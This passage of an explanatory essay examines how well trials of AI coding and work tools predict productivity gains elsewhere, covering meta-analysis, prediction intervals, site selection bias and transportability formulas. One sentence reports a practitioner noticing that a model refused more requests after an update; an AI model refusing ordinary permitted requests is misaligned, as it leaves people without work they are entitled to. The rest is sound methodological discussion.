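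In the summer of 2024, Google ran a trial in which 96 of its engineers used internal tools to add a logging service to ten files of unfamiliar code, a task that resembled their ordinary work. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports that the half who worked with three AI features took 96 minutes on average, against 114 for the other half. After adjustment for seniority and other differences, the reduction in time was 21%, with an interval from 40% less time to 3% more. A 21% reduction in time is a 27% gain in speed, very close to the figure from the three companies. Paradis and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and the 2022 one mainly to the participants, since Peng and colleagues recruited freelancers with more varied skills. The tasks also differed, so the comparison can't show whether the participants or the tasks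 were responsible.

A later Microsoft study, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), followed tens of thousands of the company's engineers from January to April 2026. It estimated that those who adopted Claude Code or Copilot's command-line version merged 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. These engineers had been able to use Copilot in their code editors for several years, so the 24% comes on top of whatever they had already gained and is not directly comparable to the earlier 26%. The engineers also chose whether to adopt the new tools, so the estimate depends on the statistical adjustment for that choice.

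### Novices, experts and agents

Most of these studies also compared people with different amounts of experience, as did *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), which followed more than 5,000 customer support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 14% on average and by 34% for novices. The journal version (Brynjolfsson et al., 2025) put the average at 15%. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work declined a little.

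The table adds a contrasting case, reported in the evidence review *AI and jobs* (2025), in which 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs could ask GPT-4 for business advice over WhatsApp.

| Study | Work | Average effect | Who gained more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Toy web server | 56% less time | Less experienced programmers |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Customer support | 15% more issues resolved per hour | Novices |
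| Cui and colleagues | Everyday work at three companies | 26% more pull requests | Newer and junior staff |
| Paradis and colleagues | Set task at Google | 21% less time | Possibly senior staff |
| Kenyan trial in *AI and jobs* | Running a small business | No overall effect | Stronger businesses (15% more revenue); weaker ones lost 8% |

The programming results are less reliable than the last column suggests. At Microsoft, the gain was 39% for developers who had joined more recently and 13% for the others, but a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in five. Senior staff at Google tended to gain more, but the tendency was far too weak to distinguish from noise. The customer-support result is the most reliable of the five.

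Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that novices gain because the assistant spreads the habits of the best workers. It has learned from successful conversations, so it gives new agents the replies that experienced agents would have given, while experienced agents learn nothing new. AI may even hinder the best workers. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, found signs that it disrupted top performers' routines.

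That explanation applies where people can use AI's output largely unchanged. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, an economist's review of research up to March 2026, includes an experiment in which 1,174 Argentine adults solved a business problem. AI help closed about three quarters of the gap between the more and the less educated. The Kenyan entrepreneurs, by contrast, received advice that could be good or bad for their particular business, and the weaker entrepreneurs were perhaps worse at telling which. The same review also describes consultants who gained or lost depending on the task. They finished 25% faster on tasks that GPT-4 could handle, but did 19 percentage points worse than colleagues without AI on a task that it couldn't.

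*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) points out that the established studies of AI and productivity tested tools that complete text or answer questions. Agents might favor a different group. An agent does the typing, looking up and debugging that slow novices down, but the person still has to specify the work and judge the result, which both take experience. If an agent were reliable enough to need little checking, however, a novice could finish work that was previously out of reach.

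The most recent evidence suggests that experience with AI agents matters. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), professional robotics developers worked with and without an agent on two separate days. The agent didn't help them complete more tasks, finish faster or produce better-functioning solutions. Their inexperience with agents was a major reason, and by the second day they had narrowed the gap in code quality, though not in functionality. If skill with agents now matters most, the old finding about novices is little help in predicting how much staff at an AI company will gain, because they have long experience of both the work and the tools.

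### Sixteen estimates from fourteen studies

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies and measures how far they disagree. For *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026) searched more than 10,000 records for studies that compared programming with and without AI. They found 14 studies of productivity, which gave 16 estimates. The 14 include METR's first trial, the Google trial, the company experiments and the web-server experiment.

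Some of these studies measured time and others counted changes to code, so Maier and colleagues converted every result to a common scale called Hedges' g. This is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation among individuals, with a small correction for sample size. The pooled effect was 0.33, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.58.

The time saved at a g of 0.33 depends on how much people's task times normally differ. In the Google trial, the standard deviation of the logarithm of task time was 0.69, so a g of 0.33 would correspond to 0.23 on the logarithmic scale, or about 20% less time. On a task where people's times differed half as much on that scale, the same g would mean only 11% less time.

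The studies' results differed far more than chance would explain. Maier and colleagues report an I² of 99%. I² is the share of the variation between estimates that reflects real differences instead of sampling noise. It is a poor measure of how large those differences are, because it approaches 100% when the studies are very precise, even if the effects differ only slightly. A forecaster needs τ, the standard deviation of the true effects across studies. In this meta-analysis τ is 0.47 (its square, the between-study variance, is 0.22), which is larger than the average effect.

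The setting accounts for about 36% of that variance. The average g was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and neither of the last two differed significantly from zero. Effects didn't differ significantly by programming language, AI tool or level of experience, but 16 estimates are too few to detect anything but a very strong pattern. Studies with a lower risk of bias found smaller effects, averaging 0.08 against 0.50 for the rest, although this difference could be due to chance.

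When Maier and colleagues added the studies one by one in order of publication, the pooled effect settled at about 0.33 and did not grow as models improved. They infer that model capability may not be the main source of the gains. The result does not support this inference, because a running average changes slowly once it includes a dozen studies, and publication dates are a poor record of which tools people used. For example, the company experiments appeared in 2024 but tested the 2022 and 2023 versions of Copilot. The earliest studies were also laboratory experiments, while most of the later ones took place in companies or open-source projects, where effects are smaller, so the change in setting could have hidden an improvement in the tools.

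*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* compared generations of tools directly and did find larger gains with newer ones. It matched more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of their AI use. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, the small saved changes that make up a project's history, by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. The choice of outcome matters as much as the generation of the tool, since the gain with autonomous agents is only 50% when measured in projects instead of commits.

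### A range for the next setting

The confidence interval of a pooled effect is a range for the average across all settings. Forecasters usually care about one setting that nobody has studied, and for that they need a prediction interval, which is a range for the true effect in a new setting drawn from the same population as the old ones. On the logarithmic scale the two intervals are

confidence interval: average ± 1.96 × SE

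prediction interval: average ± 1.96 × √(SE² + τ²)

where SE is the standard error of the average.

In an invented example, a set of trials finds that the logarithm of the speed factor averages 0.10, with a standard error of 0.05, and that the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.25 between settings. The confidence interval for the average runs from 0.00 to 0.20, which gives speed factors from 1.00 to 1.22. For a new setting, the square root of the sum of the squared standard error and squared standard deviation is about 0.255, so the interval runs from −0.40 to 0.60, which gives speed factors from about 0.67 to 1.82. An analyst could truthfully report that AI speeds people up on average, even though there is a 35% chance that it would slow them down in the next company to try it.

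Running more trials would hardly narrow the range for a new setting. Even with infinitely many trials and a standard error of zero, the range would still be 0.68 to 1.80. Trials that resemble the new setting more closely would narrow it much more. If they reduced τ from 0.25 to 0.10 and everything else stayed the same, the range would be 0.89 to 1.38.

The figures from Maier and colleagues give a prediction interval for g from about −0.6 to 1.3. With the standard deviation from the Google trial, this converts to a range from roughly 50% more time to 60% less. Knowing that the new setting is a company lowers the central estimate to 0.19 but narrows the interval only slightly, to about −0.7 to 1.1, because most of the spread between studies remains and only four of the estimates come from companies.

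The same reasoning applies to a single trial, but one trial can't show the spread between trials, so the analyst has to take τ from elsewhere. Most commentary on METR's first trial implicitly set τ to zero by treating the 19% slowdown as a fact about AI and programmers in general. The meta-analysis suggests a τ of about 0.3 on the scale of log time (0.47 × 0.69 is 0.32). With that value, the METR result implies that the true effect in another trial setting in early 2025 could have been anywhere from about 49% less time to 177% more. The range is this wide because both METR's setting and the new one may have been unusual. With the same τ, the chance that AI slowed programmers down on average across all such settings is about 71%. The clear slowdown METR found among 16 developers was therefore compatible with large gains elsewhere at the same time and with the same tools.

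A prediction interval assumes that the new setting comes from the same population as the old studies. The meta-analysis covers studies published up to 2025, mostly of tools that have since been replaced, so research staff at an AI company in late 2026 barely fit that assumption. The interval is probably too narrow for them and may be centered on the wrong value.

### How to estimate the spread

Estimates from different studies would vary even if the true effect were the same everywhere, so an analyst has to subtract the variation that noise would produce. The abstract of the journal version of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* notes that results varied across the experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and the electronics manufacturer, where the estimated gains were 27%, 18% and 54%. The standard deviation of these estimates is about 19 percentage points, but given their standard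 errors, noise alone would produce a standard deviation of about 28. The best estimate of the real spread between these companies is therefore zero, but it is a very poor estimate, because with so much noise the true effects could easily differ by 20 points undetected.

Development economists faced this problem earlier and had more data. Rachael Meager (2019) reanalyzed seven randomized trials of microcredit, or small loans to poor households, in seven countries. Meager applied partial pooling to whole studies instead of individual people, estimating the average effect, the spread between countries and each country's own effect together. About 60% of the variation between the studies was sampling noise. The effects therefore differed less between countries than the separate results had suggested, and evidence from one country was a fairly good guide to the effect in another.

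Eva Vivalt (2020) studied a much larger collection, with results from 635 papers on 20 types of development program, and found much more real variation. For the typical combination of program and outcome, earlier results correctly predicted whether the effect in another study would be positive or negative only about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Some of the variation was predictable, as programs run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after accounting for the size of the studies. The gap between laboratory and company results in programming looks similar, with the largest effects where researchers control the conditions most closely.

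Meager and Vivalt reached different conclusions about how well results generalize, and both could be right about the studies they examined. How much an effect varies has to be measured separately for each kind of intervention. For AI tools, the record consists of 16 estimates of various outcomes, so the estimate of τ is very uncertain and any prediction interval based on it is approximate.

### Laboratory biology and a disowned study of materials research

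AI research involves more than programming, so evidence from other technical work would be valuable. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a careful trial that randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. They attempted five laboratory tasks without human guidance over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The main outcome was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed it, far too few to show a difference in either direction.

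On the cell culture task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. Hong and colleagues used partial pooling across the tasks and estimated that, on a new task of the same type, AI would multiply the chance of success by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could also lower it. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, and five tasks provide little information about how much tasks differ. Still, the estimate applies to work outside the trial, which studies of AI and programming seldom try to predict. The range covers new tasks and new participants, but not new models or people who already know how to work in a laboratory.

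In May 2025, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced that it had no confidence in the data or findings of *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a widely discussed 2024 paper by one of its doctoral students, and asked for it to be withdrawn from public circulation. The paper had seemed to provide evidence about professional researchers, which forecasters lacked. It reported that an AI tool was introduced in random order among 1,018 scientists at a company that develops new materials, and that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials. It also claimed that the best scientists nearly doubled their output while the bottom third gained little, because the best were better at judging which of the AI's suggestions to pursue.

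Forecasts should not rely on the paper or on arguments based on it. Economists and journalists had cited it prominently for months, partly because there was almost nothing to compare it with, whereas a false result about code completion would have stood out against a dozen other studies. The paper's claim that AI favors the best researchers now needs other evidence, and the studies of programmers, support agents and entrepreneurs disagree about who gains most.

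## Why a sound trial can mislead about another setting

A forecaster can use how much results vary between settings to estimate the size of the error to expect when applying a trial's result somewhere new, but not the error's cause or direction. Economists and philosophers have long debated what causes such errors and which direction they take, mostly in connection with trials of schooling, health and anti-poverty programs. Most of their arguments also apply to AI.

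### What randomization secures

In the best-known critique, *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018), the economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright accept that a well-run trial gives an unbiased estimate of an average effect, meaning that the estimate would be right on average over many repetitions. But that average covers only the people who took part. Extending it to anyone else, even to the population they came from, requires a further argument that the trial itself can't provide.

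Randomized trials rarely choose their participants at random. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review for physicians, notes that randomly assigning treatment makes a comparison fair, but representing a wider population would require random sampling, which is almost impossible in a clinical trial. METR didn't draw its first 16 developers at random from all programmers either.

Deaton and Cartwright complain that researchers check a trial's estimate strictly but hardly check the case for applying it elsewhere. If someone applies a rigorous estimate to another setting because the two seem similar, the conclusion is only as good as the claim of similarity. Repeating the trial doesn't necessarily help. They borrow Bertrand Russell's example of a chicken that concludes, after many mornings, that the farmer always comes to feed her, until the morning he wrings her neck. A randomized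 trial of the farmer's visits would have given her the same wrong answer, because she didn't understand why he was feeding her.

Some effects also change once everybody gets the treatment. If a few cocoa farmers learn to use fertilizer better, they sell more cocoa at the going price and earn more, but if all cocoa farmers learn it, the price falls and their incomes may fall too. Similarly, one programmer with an AI agent can rely on colleagues to review the extra code, but those colleagues will have much less time for it once they all have agents.

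### Support factors

Cartwright's explanation of why effects differ is that a cause seldom works alone. It needs support factors, which are other conditions without which it does nothing. A television left on can burn down a house, but only if, say, the wiring is faulty and there is something nearby to catch fire. In outline, Deaton and Cartwright write the outcome for one person as

outcome = θ(w) × T + other causes

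where T is 1 if the person gets the treatment and 0 otherwise, w stands for the person's support factors, and θ(w) is the effect of the treatment given those factors. A trial estimates the average of θ(w) among its participants. Another population has the same average effect only if its average θ(w) is the same, and support factors are likely to vary from place to place.

Suppose a coding agent halves the time a task takes if the project has both up-to-date documentation and automatic tests that catch the agent's mistakes, and saves nothing otherwise. Suppose also that all tasks take equally long by hand. If 40% of the tasks in a trial have both, the average saving is 20%. At a company where 90% have both, it would be 45%. Knowing how common each factor is separately isn't enough to predict the saving. If half of a company's tasks have good tests and half have good documentation, the saving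 is 25% if these are the same tasks and zero if they are different ones.

*When randomization is not enough*, a medical article, uses Cartwright's idea to explain why trials of beta-blockers disagree. The drugs have the same effect on the body everywhere, but whether patients benefit depends on the conditions around them. Conditional cash transfers, which pay parents to send their children to school, have succeeded in many countries because their support factors are common. Parents want money and don't much object to schooling, and a staffed school is usually nearby. Even so, Deaton and Cartwright cite 29 estimates of the effect on attendance that range from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 38.

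The benefit of AI can depend on different factors in different settings. For an open-source maintainer, it may depend mainly on how well the model handles an old and complicated codebase. For a researcher at an AI company, it may depend on whether an agent can launch experiments on the company's chips, and METR's trials of open-source work provide no evidence about that.

### The extrapolator's circle

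A forecaster who applies METR's 18% time saving to an AI company's research staff has to assume that the staff are like METR's participants in whatever determines the effect of AI. To check this, the forecaster would need to know how AI affects the staff's work, and anyone who knew that wouldn't need METR's result. The philosopher Daniel Steel called this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

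The US Department of Education told schools to look for programs that had worked in "school settings similar to yours", but Deaton and Cartwright note that it didn't define "similar". Statistical adjustment has the same problem, because the analyst has to know which factors to adjust for. Randomization lets researchers estimate an effect without knowing what else affects the outcome, but anyone who wants to use the result elsewhere needs to know.

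Steel thought researchers could escape the circle, because they don't need to know everything about the target. If they understand the steps by which a cause produces its effect, they only have to compare the steps where the two settings are likely to differ. For example, if a substance harms rats, toxicologists can learn something about whether it would harm people by comparing how the two species break it down, without giving it to anyone.

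The steps in using a coding agent are roughly describing the task, waiting, checking the result and repairing it. METR labelled screen recordings from its first trial in enough detail to time these steps. A company could record a few of its researchers for a week, with no control group, and compare their times with those from the trial. If its researchers spent half as long on checking as the trial's participants did, that would be evidence that AI saves them more time than it saved the participants. This inference would still assume that the other steps, and doing the work by hand, take about as long in both settings.

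### Ten early sites and 101 later ones

Even a large collection of trials can mislead if the places that host them are unusual. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, tested for this using trials of letters that the company Opower mailed to American households. The letters compared each household's electricity use with its neighbors' and suggested ways to save. By February 2013, 58 utilities had tried the letters in 111 randomized trials covering 8.6 million households.

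Allcott used the first ten trials to predict the results of the next 101. Conditions for prediction were favorable because the letters were nearly the same everywhere, the ten trials included about 508,000 households across the country, and Allcott could adjust for differences in income, housing and energy use.

The letters cut electricity use by an average of 1.71% at the first ten sites and 1.26% at the later sites. Two methods of adjusting for differences between the households predicted savings of 1.67% and 1.92% for the later sites. The second prediction was less accurate than the unadjusted 1.71%. In the early trials, homes with electric heating had saved about one percentage point more than other homes, and such homes were three times as common at the later sites, so the second method adjusted the prediction upward even though actual savings were lower. Across individual sites, the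 predictions did not correlate with the results. For a national program, errors of this size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The effects at the 111 sites had a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points, so the average of ten randomly chosen sites would be within about 0.3 points of the overall average 95% of the time. Allcott traced part of the gap to which utilities and households went first. Utilities in wealthier and more environmentally minded areas adopted the letters early, and their customers responded more. Many utilities also began with the households that used the most electricity and therefore had the most to save. This was a sensible way to run the program, but it made the early results a poor guide to the later ones.

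The size of this bias follows from a short formula. If each site has some probability p of hosting a trial and some effect e, then in a large population

average effect at trial sites − average effect at all sites = covariance of p and e ÷ average p

The covariance is positive if sites with larger effects are more likely to take part. The number of trials doesn't appear in the formula, so running more of them won't remove the bias. Suppose half of all companies gain 10% from an AI tool and half gain 30%, and those with the larger gain are three times as likely to host a trial. The average gain in the trials will be about 25%, but the average across all companies is 20%.

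Selection could make an AI trial's estimate too high or too low. Companies that have invested heavily in AI tools probably have good conditions for using them and some reason to publicize a success. But METR's second trial lost the developers who relied on AI most, which probably made its estimate too low.

### One contract and two employers

The people who deliver a treatment can also be a support factor. In the 1990s, two large trials of an operation on the neck artery accepted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. The operation became nearly twice as common after the trials, but Allcott recounts that death rates were significantly higher at hospitals that had not taken part.

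A trial in Kenya isolated this factor by randomizing who ran the program. In an earlier trial, a charity had found that pupils learned more when schools hired extra teachers on short contracts, and the government planned to hire 18,000 such teachers. In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) randomly divided 192 government primary schools into three equal groups. One group received a contract teacher through the charity World Vision, one received a teacher through the government, and one received none. The charity's teachers raised test scores by roughly 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. The government's teachers had no measurable effect.

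The contract, country, years and type of school were all the same, so adjusting for differences between pupils would not have predicted the failure. In *Scaling Up What Works*, an earlier paper on the same trial, Bold and colleagues attribute the failure to implementation constraints and the political forces that the national program triggered.

*AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026), a Center for Global Development note about trials in economics, suggests that the skill of the team that adapts and improves an AI tool may matter more than which tool it is. Staff at an AI company can ask the people who built the model for help, whereas participants in METR's first trial received basic training in Cursor.

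### The defense of trials

Defenders of trials argue that the alternatives are usually worse, not that trial results apply everywhere. In *Better LATE Than Nothing* (2010), the econometrician Guido Imbens answered criticism from Deaton and others. He argued that a credible result about one group can add a lot to a policy debate even if it doesn't generalize far, while a study that cannot establish cause and effect even for its own participants adds little.

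Observational studies have to be extrapolated too, as Deaton and Cartwright acknowledge. In a study of one company's AI usage records, the heaviest users may differ from their colleagues, and the company may differ from others. A trial at the same company removes only the first problem.

Allcott's data support the defenders here. Allcott also estimated the effect of the letters without the control groups, by comparing households' electricity use before and after the letters started. These estimates were so inaccurate that a trial at a different site predicted a site's true effect better than a before-and-after comparison at the site itself.

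For AI, an outside trial and a survey of a company's own staff may be about equally unreliable as guides to that company. The meta-analysis suggests that AI's effect on log time varies between settings with a standard deviation of 0.3, which means that the effects in two settings typically differ by a factor of about 1.5 (√2 × 0.3 is about 0.42, and e^0.42 is about 1.5). The developers in METR's first trial overestimated their own speed with AI by about the same factor. Forecasters should use both kinds of evidence, because the errors have different causes.

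Defenders also reply that replication can test whether a result transfers. Repeating a trial at randomly chosen or deliberately varied sites shows how much the effect varies. Allcott could detect the problem with the early sites only because Opower had also randomized the later ones. The Kenyan result comes from a randomized trial too, so the best evidence against careless extrapolation is experimental.

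Despite the tone of the debate, both sides accept that a sound trial can establish an effect among its participants and that applying the result elsewhere takes further evidence. Deaton and Cartwright write that they are "not against RCTs, only magical thinking about them." The two sides disagree about whether trials deserve priority over other methods. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls them the gold standard, whereas Deaton and Cartwright reject any fixed ranking of methods, because the best one depends on the question and on what people already know. Forecasters of AI progress can mostly stay out of that dispute, because they have too little evidence to ignore any of it.

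### A treatment that changes during the trial

In trials of AI, the treatment keeps changing. According to a Center for Global Development note, planned AI trials last 11.3 months on average, long enough for more than three generations of models. AI trials are on course to make up one in five of the trials that economists register, up from one in thirty less than four years earlier. The worst outcome the note describes is a wave of studies that are out of date before anyone sees the results. The note does not address whether trials are the best use of the money, but it links to earlier, more skeptical pieces, including one on the impossibility of randomizing a technological revolution.

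The 16 practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed in summer 2025 had seen similar problems within single studies. One noticed that a model refused more requests after an update, and the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches all participants at the same point in the study, the comparison can remain fair, but the result applies to a mixture of versions. If some participants use the old version and others use the new one, their treatments differ and the comparison may be biased.

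Users' skill with AI also changes. A practitioner at an AI company expected a complete novice to gain little from AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it. If researchers repeat a trial a year later and find a larger effect, they can't tell how much of the increase comes from better models and how much from more skilled users. They could separate the two by giving some of the current users the previous year's model, but only if the developer still offers it, so some practitioners want AI companies to guarantee access to fixed versions.

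The baseline also shifts, because people without the new tool still use older ones. Before Copilot, programmers already had simpler autocomplete. Suppose each year's AI makes people 1.25 times as fast as the previous year's. Annual trials comparing each model with the last would show a modest gain each time, even though after four years people would be 2.4 times as fast as at the start.

Control groups in AI trials can often use AI anyway, whereas patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug outside it. Suppose AI cuts the time for a one-hour task by 80%, and people in the control group secretly use it on 30% of their tasks. Their average is then 0.76 hours instead of one, against 0.2 hours in the AI group. The trial would measure a 3.8-fold speedup when the true speedup is fivefold. Practitioners suggest lending the control group laptops that block AI sites, or letting participants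 admit to cheating after the study without penalty. Short, supervised sessions also reduce cheating, but they are less like real work.

Recruitment also limits how well the results apply to other settings. Most of the practitioners' studies used participants who were easy to reach, and one recruited law students because practicing lawyers cost too much. Paskov and colleagues tried repeatedly to recruit more practitioners from AI companies, but only one of their 16 worked at one.

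*Principles and Guidelines* addresses many of these concerns. It recommends that researchers define the population they want to learn about, say where the findings should not be applied, and measure participants' expertise and experience with AI before assigning them to groups. It also recommends that they write down in advance how they expect AI to produce its effect, which is close to what Deaton and Cartwright ask for. Nobody has yet tested whether following the 33 guidelines improves studies, and some are expensive to follow. Testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times the sample needed to test the effect itself. For a trial like METR's first, that would mean nearly 2,000 hours of work, or almost $300,000 in pay at $150 an hour.

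According to the Center for Global Development's note, it is still an open question how to design a trial whose results will apply to later models. Researchers could test several models of different strengths and see how the time saved grows with capability, but this would work only if capability keeps growing in predictable ways. A trial designed before AI could speak, for example, would be little help in predicting the effect of voice models. The note also suggests adding a third group that gets a cheaper or weaker version, closer to what people would have in practice. For forecasts of AI research, the most useful third group would instead get the best available model with as much computing power as it can use.

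### Open-source maintainers and laboratory researchers

METR's trials with open-source developers differ from research at a leading AI company in five ways. The last column of the table gives a judgment about the likely direction of each difference, which no trial has measured.

| Difference | METR's open-source trials | Research at a leading AI company | Likely effect on AI's measured benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
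| People | Developers who know their projects well, many with little practice in AI code editors at first | Research staff who use AI agents every day | Larger |
| Task | Fixes and features for existing public projects | Designing, coding, running and interpreting experiments | Larger for new code, unclear for the rest |
| Tool | Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet at first, agents later | The newest models, including unreleased ones | Larger |
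| Outcome | Time per task | Research progress | Smaller |
| Date | 2025 and early 2026 | Late 2026 and after | Larger |

A trial's date matters even when the tool hasn't changed, because habits and workplaces adapt over time. A company that has used agents for a year has probably reorganized its code and tests around them.

The differences in tool and date are probably the largest at present. In METR's pilot, a change of model alone produced the factor of 1.8, and even the older of the two models is much newer than those in the first trial. The difference between kinds of open-source developer looks smaller, since AI's effect on speed differed by a factor of only about 1.2 between the returning and new developers in the second trial, and that could be chance. Research staff may differ more from both groups.

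METR could close most of the gap in tool and date by repeating its trials with current models. The gaps in task and outcome would remain however often it repeated the trials, so they are more serious in the long run.

The choice of outcome can even reverse the sign of the effect. Deaton and Cartwright point out that this can happen when we average the logarithms of values instead of the values themselves. Suppose AI cuts one ten-hour task to six hours but lengthens three one-hour tasks to an hour and a half each. The total falls from 13 hours to 10.5, a saving of 19%. But if we average the logarithms of the times, tasks take 19% longer. A company that cares about total hours and a researcher who cares about the typical task would draw opposite conclusions from the same data.

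With a single experiment, an AI company could close every gap except the one in outcome. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that companies often release new products in phases anyway, which creates a cheap opportunity for a trial. The company could give each new model to a random half of its research teams two weeks before the rest. It would have to randomize whole teams, because colleagues share code and advice. The result would apply to the company's own staff, tasks and tools at that date. However, it would measure only the gain over the previous model, and two weeks may be too short for people to learn to use the new one well.

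## Recalculating a trial result for a different population

A forecaster who knows how an AI company's research staff differ from METR's open-source developers can adjust the trial result instead of applying it unchanged or ignoring it. If AI helps with some tasks more than others, and the company has a different mix of tasks, the forecaster can recalculate the average effect for that mix. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) explains when such a recalculation is valid. An effect is called transportable if the experiment's results, combined with observations of the new population, are enough to determine the effect there.

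### A slowdown that becomes a speedup

Suppose a trial finds that AI slows programmers down on code they know well, with a time ratio of 1.2, but speeds them up on unfamiliar code, with a ratio of 0.7. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Familiar code makes up 80% of the work in the trial, so the average time ratio is

0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 1.10

which is a 10% slowdown. At a company where familiar code makes up only 30% of the work, the same effects give

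0.3 × 1.2 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.85

or 15% less time. AI affects each kind of task exactly as it did in the trial, and yet the slowdown has become a speedup.

The shares must be based on the hours that the work would take without AI, because the time ratios multiply those hours. A company whose staff all use AI can only record the hours they work with it. In the example, familiar code takes up 42% of those recorded hours, and an analyst who put 42% into the formula would get 0.91 instead of 0.85. The error grows as AI improves. If AI cut the time for half of the work by 90% and left the other half unchanged, the true ratio would be 0.55, but using shares of the recorded hours would give 0.92. Dividing the recorded hours for each kind of work by its time ratio gives the hours it would take without AI, and the right shares can be calculated from those.

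In general, the analyst takes the effect within each group from the trial and averages these effects using the target's group shares. Pearl and Bareinboim write this as

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

where x is the treatment, y is the outcome, z is the group, and the sum runs over all groups. The asterisk marks the target population. The expression do(x) means that somebody sets x from outside, as a coin flip does in a trial, instead of observing people who chose x for themselves. Demographers have done similar calculations for more than a century. Pearl and Bareinboim added a way to tell when this formula is right, when another one is, and when none exists.

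### Selection diagrams

Their main tool is the selection diagram. The analyst draws an ordinary causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects, then adds a square pointing to each variable whose value might be determined differently in the two populations. Leaving out a square means assuming that the variable's value is determined in the same way in both, so the analyst has to defend each omission.

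In the example, AI access and familiarity both have arrows to task time, and one square points at familiarity. No square points at task time, so a familiar task done with AI takes as long at the company as in the trial. Recalculating a time ratio only requires that the ratio of time with AI to time without it be the same in both places for equally familiar tasks, so the company's tasks could all take twice as long, with and without AI.

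Pearl and Bareinboim call a set of variables S-admissible if, in a randomized trial, knowing which population someone belongs to would not help to predict the outcome once those variables are known. The formula above is valid if the analyst has measured such a set and the treatment doesn't affect any of the variables in it. A square that points only at the treatment doesn't make the formula invalid. For example, research staff use AI much more than most open-source developers do, but that doesn't matter in itself, because the trial randomized when people could use AI. It does matter if heavy use has also made the staff more skilled, and the diagram then needs another square that points at skill. If a square points directly at the outcome, no set of measured variables is S-admissible.

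The right formula for applying a trial result to another population depends on why the two populations differ, and the same data can fit more than one explanation. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine applying the result of a Los Angeles trial to New York. The effect of the treatment varies with age, but nobody has measured age, only language proficiency, which is related to age and doesn't itself influence the effect. If proficiency differs between the cities because New Yorkers learn languages younger, the two populations may be the same age, and the result would then apply unchanged. But applying it unchanged could be badly wrong if proficiency differs because the populations differ in age. The proficiency data alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

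Self-rated skill with AI could cause the same problem. Staff at an AI company might rate themselves lower than outsiders with the same ability, because they compare themselves with expert colleagues. An analyst who reweighted a trial by these ratings would then treat skilled people as beginners.

Some modifiers come about only through the treatment. An important one is the time people spend checking an agent's output, which is zero when they work without an agent. For a variable like this, the right weights are its shares among people in the target who use AI:

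P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z | x)

A company could measure these shares without a control group. This formalizes the idea of recording a few researchers for a week and comparing how long they spend on each step. The method works only if nothing unmeasured affects both the checking and the total time. Difficult tasks probably need more checking and take longer, so the analyst would have to measure difficulty as well.

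Larger diagrams can require a long chain of such steps. Pearl's do-calculus has three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(x). An effect is transportable if these rules can turn it into an expression in which every term comes from either the trial or observations of the target. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a procedure for deciding this in any selection diagram.

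### Three assumptions

The simple formula depends on three assumptions, and for AI research each of them is doubtful.

The analyst must have measured every feature that both changes the effect and differs between the trial and the target. Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, describe this as a strong assumption that cannot be tested with the data. Features that meet only one of these conditions can be ignored. For AI, many features meet both, including familiarity with the code, practice with agents, the quality of automatic tests, and how easily an agent can run experiments. The analyst also needs to know how common each of these is at the company, which outsiders usually can't find out.

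Every group in the target population must also have had some chance of being in the trial, a condition statisticians call overlap or positivity. METR recruited regular contributors to large open-source projects, so people who train AI models on a company's private code could not have joined the trial to do that work. Dahabreh and colleagues point out that a result can still apply to people who were not eligible, but only if the eligibility rules don't involve anything that still matters after the analyst has accounted for the other variables. A rule about where people live might meet this condition, but a rule that participants must work on mature public projects probably doesn't, because the type of project may well change how much AI helps.

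Finally, the treatment must be the same, but staff at an AI company in late 2026 have much newer tools and far more computing power than METR's open-source developers had. Dahabreh and colleagues add that taking part in a trial must not itself change the outcome. Programmers may work differently when they know someone is timing them.

### Work that never appeared in the trial

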